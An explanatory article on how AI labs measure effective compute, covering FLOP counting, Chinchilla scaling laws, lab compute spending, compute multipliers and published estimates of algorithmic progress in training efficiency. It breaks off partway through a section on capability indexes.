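# Effective compute at AI labs: how efficiency gains are measured and compared with hardware growth

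## Compute, scaling laws and the uses of a lab's chips

In artificial intelligence, *compute* means the calculation that goes into building and running a model, and by extension the chips that do the calculating. AI labs, the companies that build the largest models, have made much of their progress by buying more compute. They have also found ways to get more out of each operation. Researchers combine the two in a measure called *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation that a fixed reference method would need to match a given result. Estimates of it rely on fairly simple arithmetic about how much computation training takes and how much a model improves with more.

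### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip or cluster of chips can do per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

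A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer runs the text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and nudges the parameters to shrink the error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs. The forward run takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward run, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much again. That makes 6, and so the total for a training run is roughly

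C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Take Chinchilla, a model from the lab DeepMind, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Their stated budget was 5.76 × 10²³, so the shortcut lands within about 2 percent. One H100 running at its peak would need nearly 19 years for the job, and a thousand of them about a week. (Real clusters fall well short of their peak.)

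The rule holds for *dense* models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by this method. Counting all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of about 31. The rule also omits computation that grows with the length of the passage a model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues could safely drop it because their passages ran to 1,024 tokens, but the omission matters more for models that train on very long documents.

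### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the compute, parameters and data that went into it. The error here is the *loss*, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having finitely many parameters, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Together, these two terms make up the *reducible* loss, the only part that more compute can remove. If a lab divides its compute C optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss follows a single power law, proportional to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

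*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the curve to 240 of the original data points, recovered from a published chart. It estimated α at 0.348 and β at 0.366, which makes the exponent γ about 0.18. With that exponent, doubling the compute removes about 12 percent of the reducible loss, and ten times the compute removes a third. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

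For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the refitted curve predicts a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute, if used well, lowers the loss by 0.053. The next factor of ten lowers it by 0.035, and the one after that by 0.023. Returns diminish because each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and yields two thirds of the improvement.

Most of the apparent disagreement between published exponents comes from whether they describe total loss or only the reducible part above a floor. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, which would mean a millionfold increase to halve the loss. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses 0.1, gets a factor of 1,024, and concludes that scaling is unsustainable. Both exponents describe total loss, which cannot be halved if the floor makes up most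 of it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reconciles the figures by comparing two fits to the same data. The original Chinchilla fit has an exponent of about 0.154 on reducible loss, while a plain power law with no floor gives about 0.05.

The exponent determines how much extra compute would match the gain from a better method. Suppose a new technique reduces the reducible loss by 10 percent without using more compute. Matching that gain with the old method would take 1.8 times the compute if the exponent is 0.178, and twice the compute if it is 0.154. The curve is uncertain, and even a small uncertainty in it noticeably affects the estimate of progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, calls a scaling law a local empirical model and warns that different experimental regimes can have different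 slopes.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

Training compute depends on N times D, so a lab with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the number of training tokens. Loss suffers if the model is too large to be trained well on the tokens the budget allows, or too small to benefit from all the text. The *compute-optimal* split between N and D gives the lowest loss for the budget.

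Kaplan and colleagues thought most extra compute should go into model size, with ten times the compute used to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. In one of their three methods, they set nine fixed FLOP budgets, trained models of many sizes at each budget on as many tokens as it allowed, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

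DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The improvement came from dividing the same compute differently between model size and data, not from new chips.

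The rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter, and later checks have supported it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitted equation implied about 70, which conflicted with the study's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. They attributed the discrepancy to rounded figures and a fitting program that had stopped too early, and their corrected fit gave about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the study's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2 percent, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

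That makes the ratio reliable for one training recipe and one body of text, but it can change with either. Meta fitted its own curves for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), using runs of up to 10²² FLOP, and extrapolated them 3,800-fold to a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extrapolation gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, close to the 405 billion Meta used, and 16.55 trillion training tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

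Labs also depart from the optimum on purpose. A model that will answer millions of requests should be small, because larger models use more compute per answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how labs commonly *overtrain* small models for this reason, using far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* gives figures for an extreme case, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 120 billion parameters with a lower expected loss, but that model would have needed about 15 times as much compute to generate each token.

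### Experiments, final runs and serving

A lab can use more compute in training to save compute later. How much this trade is worth depends on how the lab uses its chips. Researchers use them for experiments to find out which ideas work. Once they settle on a recipe, they start a final training run, which produces the model the lab releases. The chips then run the model to answer users' requests, which is called *serving* or *inference*.

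Most of a lab's spending on R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs, contrary to the popular picture. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving its models. The figures come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors and include projections for the last quarter of that year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with that R&D total, and does the same for two Chinese labs that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

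| Lab | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough because the cost of a final run is estimated from the model's FLOP count, an assumed price per chip-hour and an assumed level of chip use. About 40 percent of MiniMax's total also comes from one video model, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Still, exploration cost more than execution in all three cases.

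More recent figures come from Anthropic, which filed publicly for a share listing on October 26, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, or at most 27 percent. Free access accounted for up to $640 million more, and the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. These accounting categories do not exactly match the technical ones, because chips answering an Anthropic employee's question to Claude are doing serving work, whichever budget pays for it.

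An efficiency gain in one of these uses need not carry over to the others, and if it doesn't, its effect on the total is limited by that use's share of spending. Suppose OpenAI had found a technique in 2024 that halved the compute needed for its final runs but worked only at full scale. Final runs cost about $0.5 billion out of $6.8 billion, so the technique would have freed less than 4 percent of the total.

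Final runs, experiments and serving also involve different kinds of work. Final runs keep their chips busy for weeks on one carefully tuned job. Denain and Wu point out that experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A lab might therefore gain more from better job scheduling than from a better algorithm. Serving runs the model forward without adjusting its parameters. A training method that reaches a lower loss with the same number of parameters doesn't change the compute needed to serve each token, though it may let the lab serve a smaller model of the same quality.

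Sometimes an efficiency gain in one use of a lab's chips also helps another. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. This is essentially the same work as serving users, so software that serves users faster will speed it up too.

An outsider also can't judge a lab's total compute use from its latest model. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's research and development spending on compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

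Labs can shift chips between uses, so they have a strong reason to economise on any of them. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as one resource shared by all workloads and does not disclose how the company divides it. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an industry commentary from Second Thoughts, reports that botched attempts to free up capacity made Anthropic's coding tool worse on at least three occasions, one of which lasted over a month. A saving that degrades the answers is not an efficiency gain, but counting only chips or tokens would not reveal the difference.

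### Common scales for models and chips

Quality therefore has to be measured separately, and loss is a poor measure for comparing labs because it depends on how each lab cuts text into tokens and companies seldom publish it. A *capability index*, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one score. Different models are tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks, so a statistical fit can estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. This puts old and new models on one scale, even when the easy benchmarks no longer distinguish between the newer ones. The units are arbitrary, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable.

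Labs use chips of several makes and generations, and the usual unit for adding them up is the *H100 equivalent*. Each chip counts as its peak FLOP/s divided by that of an H100, so a chip with twice the peak counts as two. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents, and estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the operational supply at the end of 2025.

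Converting chips to H100 equivalents by peak performance is convenient but a bit crude. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100 equivalent. But it moves data more slowly in memory and between chips, so Denain and Wu assume that labs get less out of it. The conversion also depends on numerical precision, because chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, and the speedup varies by chip.

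Electrical power is another common measure of computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It about tripled each year, and computation grew even faster if the newer chips do more work per watt.

All of these are measures of equipment, so the publication of the Chinchilla paper did not change them. If a lab kept the same buildings, chips and power supply for a year, its staff would still learn to train better models on those chips and to answer more requests with them. Measures of equipment don't show how much more the lab can do with the same machines.

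## What effective compute means

Effective compute is the amount of physical compute that a fixed reference method, usually an older one, would have needed to match the result of a training run. When a lab learns to train a better model on the same chips, this measure expresses the gain in the same unit as the chips' work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods, which is called the *compute multiplier*.

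*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the prospect of very fast AI progress, applies the idea to two OpenAI models released about four years apart. Training GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 11,000 times as much. The paper assumes that methods became three times as efficient each year, or 81 times as efficient over four years. On that assumption, effective compute grew by a factor of nearly 900,000 (11,000 × 81), and matching GPT-4 with GPT-2's methods would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

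Effective compute describes a hypothetical training run that nobody has done or is likely to do, so every figure for it includes an estimate, even when the lab knows its physical compute exactly.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) explains how to estimate the multiplier, which it calls the *compute-equivalent gain*.

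1. Train a model with the old method, using compute C, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method, using the same C, and record its performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would match the new model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The models should all be compute-optimal. Otherwise the ratio partly reflects somebody's poor choice of model size.

### From a lower loss to a multiplier

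The third step usually relies on a scaling law. Suppose that the old method's reducible loss R follows a power law, R = K × C^(−γ), where K is a constant. With compute C the old method reaches a loss of R_old and the new one reaches R_new. The old method would need compute C′ to reach R_new, so K × C′^(−γ) = R_new. Dividing one equation by the other removes K:

(C′/C)^(−γ) = R_new / R_old

M = C′/C = (R_old / R_new)^(1/γ)

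Here M is the multiplier. Because the exponent γ is small, 1/γ is large, and small differences in loss produce large differences in M. For example, a technique that cuts the reducible loss by 10 percent makes R_old / R_new about 1.11. The same measured improvement gives a multiplier of about 2 if γ is 0.15 and about 8 if γ is 0.05.

Published exponents vary this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports measured exponents of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and 0.067 for an LSTM, the older design it replaced.

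| Exponent | Origin | M for a 10% cut | M for a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.154 | original Chinchilla fit | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.093 | Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.067 | LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues | 4.8 | 28 |
| 0.05 | Kaplan and colleagues' fit to total loss | 8.2 | 87 |

The bottom row makes it easy to see a common slip, applying Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for total loss to a cut in reducible loss. At Chinchilla's scale, a 10 percent cut in reducible loss lowers total loss from about 1.974 to 1.958. With those totals and an exponent of 0.05, the formula gives a multiplier of about 1.2.

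The other rows are harder to dismiss. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the Chinchilla team used different text and split it into tokens differently, and either difference could change the exponent. The LSTM also differs from the Transformer in design. The formula uses the exponent of the *reference* method because the old curve has to be extended to the new result. A lab therefore gets a larger multiplier for the same cut in loss if it measures its gains against an LSTM rather than a Transformer.

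### Four choices behind every figure

An effective-compute figure depends on the fitted curve, the reference method, the performance measure, the scale of the comparison, and what counts as part of the method.

Whether a lab appears to have made progress can depend on the reference method. Suppose a lab trains a new model every year with more compute than the last, always using the same sparse Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the multiplier would grow by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stay at 2 relative to a dense Transformer. The lab has invented nothing new, and the first multiplier grows only because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs grow. The 63 percent is an extrapolation from small experiments, but measured progress would depend on the reference method whatever the exact rate.

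The size of an efficiency gain depends just as much on how performance is measured. Google's Minerva is a language model with extra training on carefully cleaned mathematical and scientific text. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this training was worth a 1,700-fold increase in compute on MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and a fivefold increase on GSM8K, an easier one. They doubted their highest estimates, but their more cautious method, which compares only models that Google had trained, still gave more than 67-fold for MATH and less than ninefold for GSM8K.

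Loss is less erratic than benchmark scores, but it misses some improvements. A model that reasons step by step before it answers can solve more problems without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Loss also can't be compared across training datasets, because each has its own minimum achievable loss. Patel and Han (2026) compared datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, so they had to score their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

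Even with a single benchmark, researchers have to choose a level of performance to measure against. An early OpenAI approach to algorithmic efficiency tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the result is sensitive to the choice of benchmark and threshold. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, notes that estimates of how long the required compute takes to halve can differ by a factor of ten, depending on the level chosen.

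Choosing a performance level at which to compare two methods also means choosing a scale, because each level corresponds to an amount of compute. If the methods have the same exponent, the new one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and their curves are parallel on a chart with logarithmic axes. If the exponents differ, the multiplier grows or shrinks in proportion to C^(γ_new/γ_old − 1). With the exponents for the Transformer and the LSTM, it grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), techniques meant for large training runs even made small models worse, and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

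When the curves aren't parallel, the direction of the comparison matters too. Ho observes that people often confuse how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one with how much less the new method needs to match the old. Using the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a report could give the efficiency gain as either about 15-fold or about 7-fold. An LSTM would need about 15 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, while a Transformer would need about a seventh as much to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP.

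The measured efficiency gain also depends on whether better data counts as an improvement in method. Patel and Han combined publicly known model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the largest size, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one multiplied efficiency by 3.7, and switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data multiplied it by 12. Changing both multiplied it by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, far below the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

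Training after the main run makes the boundary less clear. Toolformer is a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The extra training took about 0.1 percent of the original compute, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it produced a more than 20-fold gain in effective compute on some benchmarks. Estimates that include such techniques will show much faster progress than those that count only the main run, but the gain may apply only to tasks where the tools are useful.

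### How it differs from utilisation, price and capability

Physical compute is the number of operations that the chips performed, not adjusted for better methods. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that goes into operations the model requires. If a lab raises its utilisation from 30 to 40 percent, it can do a third more training in a month on the same cluster. Its physical and effective compute both rise by a third, so the multiplier does not change.

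The distinction is less clear when people count chips instead of operations. *Compute Multipliers*, a practitioner's blog post from 2023, explains a 20 percent efficiency gain as the equivalent of having 20 percent more GPUs. In practice the gain is slightly better than that, because chips in a bigger cluster spend more time exchanging data, so a cluster with 20 percent more of them might be only 18 percent faster. But counting chips can also make better software look like a better algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a technique for handling a model's memory traffic, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Its multiplier is therefore 1 when measured in FLOP but more than 1 when measured in chip-hours.

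Price reflects even more factors. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, between late 2022 and late 2024. Cheaper chips, smaller models, better serving software and thinner profit margins can all lower such a price. The 280-fold figure also concerns using a model, while the usual multiplier concerns training one, and Lu warns against comparing the two directly.

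Ten times the effective compute lowers a model's loss as much as ten times the physical compute would, with the same diminishing returns, so it does not make the model ten times as capable. Two models with equal effective compute perform equally well on the chosen measure, but one may still be much worse at something else.

Lu proposes a different way to separate these quantities. He reads the C in a scaling law as *logical compute*, the work that a model would require if it were dense and used one numerical precision throughout, however the lab actually runs it. The physical burden, which he measures as energy, is then

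power × time = C_logical / E_logical

where E_logical is the logical compute obtained per joule. He breaks this efficiency down roughly into four factors, for the chips, the numerical precision, the architecture and the surrounding systems. On this reading, a lab that switches to lower-precision arithmetic without hurting its model stays at the same point on the scaling curve and gets there with less energy. Utilisation is related, but it compares the same work with the chips' advertised peak speed instead of the energy they use.

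A fixed baseline is useful because if every engineering trick changed the meaning of C, it would be hard to tell an efficiency gain from a change in bookkeeping. But this approach is hard to apply to sparse models such as Trinity Large, because it isn't obvious which dense model to compare them with. A dense model with all of Trinity's parameters would require far more computation than Trinity performs, and might also be a better model. The natural alternative is the dense model that reaches the same loss, but that comparison measures effective compute, with a dense Transformer as the reference method.

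### Where the definition strains

When the reference method could never reach the new result, Gundlach and colleagues call the multiplier undefined or, informally, infinite. Davidson and colleagues give the example of software that lets a language model run code, store memories and browse the web. No amount of training would let a model without it do these things, so they call the gain "not meaningful" and suggest comparing two systems that both have such software.

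The multiplier can become misleadingly large well before that point. Suppose that the old method's loss levels off at 2.00 and approaches that level as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.15. Lowering the loss from 2.10 to 2.01 removes nine tenths of the remaining reducible loss and takes 4.6 million times as much compute. A new method that reached 2.01 with the compute the old one needs for 2.10 would therefore have a multiplier in the millions, for an improvement that users might barely notice. If it reached 1.99, it would have no multiplier, because the old method can't reach that loss with any amount of compute. A very large multiplier may just mean that the old method had almost stopped improving.

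A more ordinary problem is that the multiplier penalizes overtrained models for their extra training compute but ignores the compute they save when served. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to the original Chinchilla curve, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes the multiplier roughly a third. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit makes it roughly a tenth. Both figures isolate the choice of model size and ignore anything else that Alibaba improved. By this measure most of the training compute was wasted, even though the compute-optimal model on the original curve would have about 32 billion parameters and need four times as much compute for every token it served.

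An alternative convention measures the multiplier between compute-optimal models, then applies it to all the physical compute in a run, however the lab divided it between parameters and data. This counts the full 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Alibaba's run, so the two conventions differ by a factor of three to ten for the same model. The case isn't unusual. Patel and Han say that frontier models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data. The definition is still valid here, but it measures only training, while the lab was trying to minimise the combined cost of training and serving.

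The opposite trade is to train less and let the model reason for longer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. They also use more compute for every answer. Davidson and colleagues list this kind of cost separately. In their survey, asking a model to think step by step was worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute and made answers about ten times as expensive. Generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose the best was worth more than a 26-fold increase and made answers 200 times as expensive.

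Whether such a trade saves compute depends on how many answers the model gives. Suppose a lab has a compute-optimal model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and wants the equivalent of ten times the training compute. It could train a model about 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times the data, which would take an extra 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Or it could have the existing model write 5,000 tokens per answer instead of 500. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, each answer would then take 10¹⁵ FLOP, against about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ from the larger model. The longer answers use less compute in total until the model has given about 16 billion of them, after which the larger model would have used less. The effective compute multiplier is ten in either case, so it doesn't show which option uses less compute.

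*Distillation*, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is also hard to express as effective compute. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. This suggests a multiplier of more than 30, but only if the compute used to train BERT is excluded. Epoch AI adds that distillation isn't equivalent to extra compute in general, because it reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't let a lab surpass its best model.

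The hardest case is a new paradigm in which capability rises much faster with each doubling of compute. Suppose one doubling under a new training method brings the improvement that now takes a thousandfold increase. A lab that doubles its compute four times will have used 16 times the physical compute. Its effective compute will have risen by a factor of 1,000⁴, or a trillion, measured against the old method, but only 16-fold measured against the new one, with no improvement in efficiency. Both figures are correct, but the trillion can't be tested because nobody could ever run the old method at that scale, and it is little help in predicting what the lab's next doubling will bring. Gundlach and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the LSTM, which is that progress can look exponential relative to a fixed old method even when there is none relative to the models labs already have.

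### Whether the notion is usable

These difficulties have led some people to reject effective compute. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Thomas Larsen argues that people rarely specify the date of the reference method, the scale or the benchmark, and that the number has no clear meaning without them. He mainly criticizes the labs' safety policies, which have used growth in effective compute to decide when a model needs new tests (at Anthropic, after a fourfold rise). He found that Anthropic's definition listed loss as a possible measure but didn't specify which techniques belonged to the baseline, or how to treat improvements made after training that leave loss unchanged. OpenAI promised new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, but its policy didn't define the term.

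Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly, and test a model thoroughly each time its score on a benchmark that is cheap to run rises by 5 percent. One commenter asked why the policies shouldn't use plain FLOP, since it at least has a definite value. Larsen answered that a big algorithmic improvement could make two models with the same FLOP count differ greatly in capability. He concedes that benchmarks are easier to game than FLOP, but thinks effective compute can be gamed too, since a lab could let its model do badly on the relevant benchmark and report that its effective compute hadn't grown.

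There is a strong case for basing safety thresholds on benchmark scores instead of effective compute. A threshold has to keep its meaning as methods change, and it has to cover models that nobody has built yet, for which the definition of effective compute is weakest. But effective compute is also used to compare a better method with a larger order of chips, and a benchmark score can't do that. A lab choosing between hiring researchers and buying hardware needs to measure the gains from both in the same unit.

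The measure can work well enough for that purpose between similar methods at similar scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that if the multiplier is the same at every scale, any performance threshold will give the same answer. Their scaling exponents show how close to constant it is. The exponent is 0.093 for their modern Transformer and 0.089 for a version with 2017-style components, so the multiplier changes by only about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. A multiplier measured at one scale is therefore a fair guide to its value at ten times the compute. However, their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and they did not test whether the curves stay parallel in models thousands of times larger.

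*Compute Multipliers* describes how a practitioner would use the measure in this narrower way. The practitioner fixes the test loss in advance, compares a discovery with the method currently in use, and counts it only if it improves efficiency at all model sizes. These rules supply most of what Larsen finds missing, but they also limit how widely the result applies. Estimating ten years of progress requires either multiplying many such comparisons, each made at a different scale and against a different reference method, or extrapolating a ten-year-old method to a size at which nobody has tried it.

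## How fast training efficiency has improved

Training a model to a given standard takes less compute each year. Published estimates of the annual reduction range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold. Over three years, a 3-fold annual gain cuts the required compute to a 27th, while a 60-fold gain cuts it to less than a 200,000th. Some researchers instead report a halving time, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln r months for an r-fold annual gain. This is about seven and a half months for a 3-fold gain and two months for a 60-fold gain.

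Some of this spread is noise from small datasets. The rest arises because researchers use the phrase "algorithmic progress" for several different quantities.

### Matching one old result

The simplest way to measure gains in training efficiency is to pick an old result and find the least compute that later methods need to reproduce it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute open-source versions of later classifiers each needed to match that accuracy.

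Training AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GoogLeNet matched its performance in 2014 with 4.3 times less compute, ShuffleNet in 2017 with 21 times less, and EfficientNet-b0 in 2019 with 44 times less. Efficiency therefore improved about 1.7-fold a year, halving the compute needed every 16 months. Lu still uses this rate as a historical reference in 2026.

The method does not fit a curve, so it yields no statistical interval. Its main weakness is that the result depends on the task and the starting date. OpenAI also reported that a Transformer matched an older translation system with 61 times less compute after three years, or about 4-fold a year. In the computer game Dota 2, a second version of OpenAI's system surpassed the first with a fifth of the compute after three months, a pace equivalent to 625-fold a year. OpenAI explains that a new capability usually takes a lot of compute to reach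 the first time, and that refined versions then need much less. Measurements that start at a breakthrough will therefore show very fast progress.

The AlexNet figure also leaves out AlexNet's own gains over earlier models and the experiments that produced each later model. Another method gives a faster rate, even for ImageNet. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers in 2022 and found that the required compute halved every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the 95 percent confidence interval for this estimate as 4 to 25 months, a range that includes the AlexNet rate.

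### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried that statistical approach over to text. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let each of the N parameters and D training tokens count for more as the years pass:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference date. The rates α′ and β′ describe how fast the field learns to make better use of parameters and data. Substituting the last two lines into the first gives

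L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−αα′(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−ββ′(Y − Y₀))

In this model, each reducible loss term shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, even if model size and the amount of training text stay the same. Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters (α′) and effective data (β′) add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (α′ + β′) years. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

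The data came from about 200 papers, plus 25 models the team evaluated itself. Of more than 400 models, 231 had all the necessary details: a publication date, a parameter count, a dataset size and a loss on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation, tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and chose one that did about as well as any and gave a single rate of progress. That version sets E, the floor, to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

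The required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold annual gain, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2 to 6. The 95 percent interval covers only uncertainty within the chosen equation. Pooling the ten best equations gives a similar median of 7.8 months but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6-fold to 256-fold a year.

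The biggest difficulty is that researchers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell clearly from the data which of them lowered the loss. The equation also assumes that all labs have equally good methods on any given date. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, has since called this "clearly false" in Epoch AI's newsletter. He reports an argument by another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but it didn't change the numbers much.

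Extrapolating the rate over long periods is even riskier. Between 2014 and 2023 it compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between two actual models. Their equation also applies the same gain to training runs of every size. In small experiments, at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues measured a total gain of only 7.9-fold over LSTMs from all the innovations they tested.

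Other figures seem to support the result, though the agreement may be partly luck. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with a figure of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3-fold a year inferred from falling prices. Amodei's figure is a guess about 2025, and the price-based estimate concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

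### Joining a capability index to training compute

The 2024 study covers only *pre-training*, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now also get large gains from post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. These gains show up on benchmarks more than in loss, so tracking them over several years requires a capability index.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale. They assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

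score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

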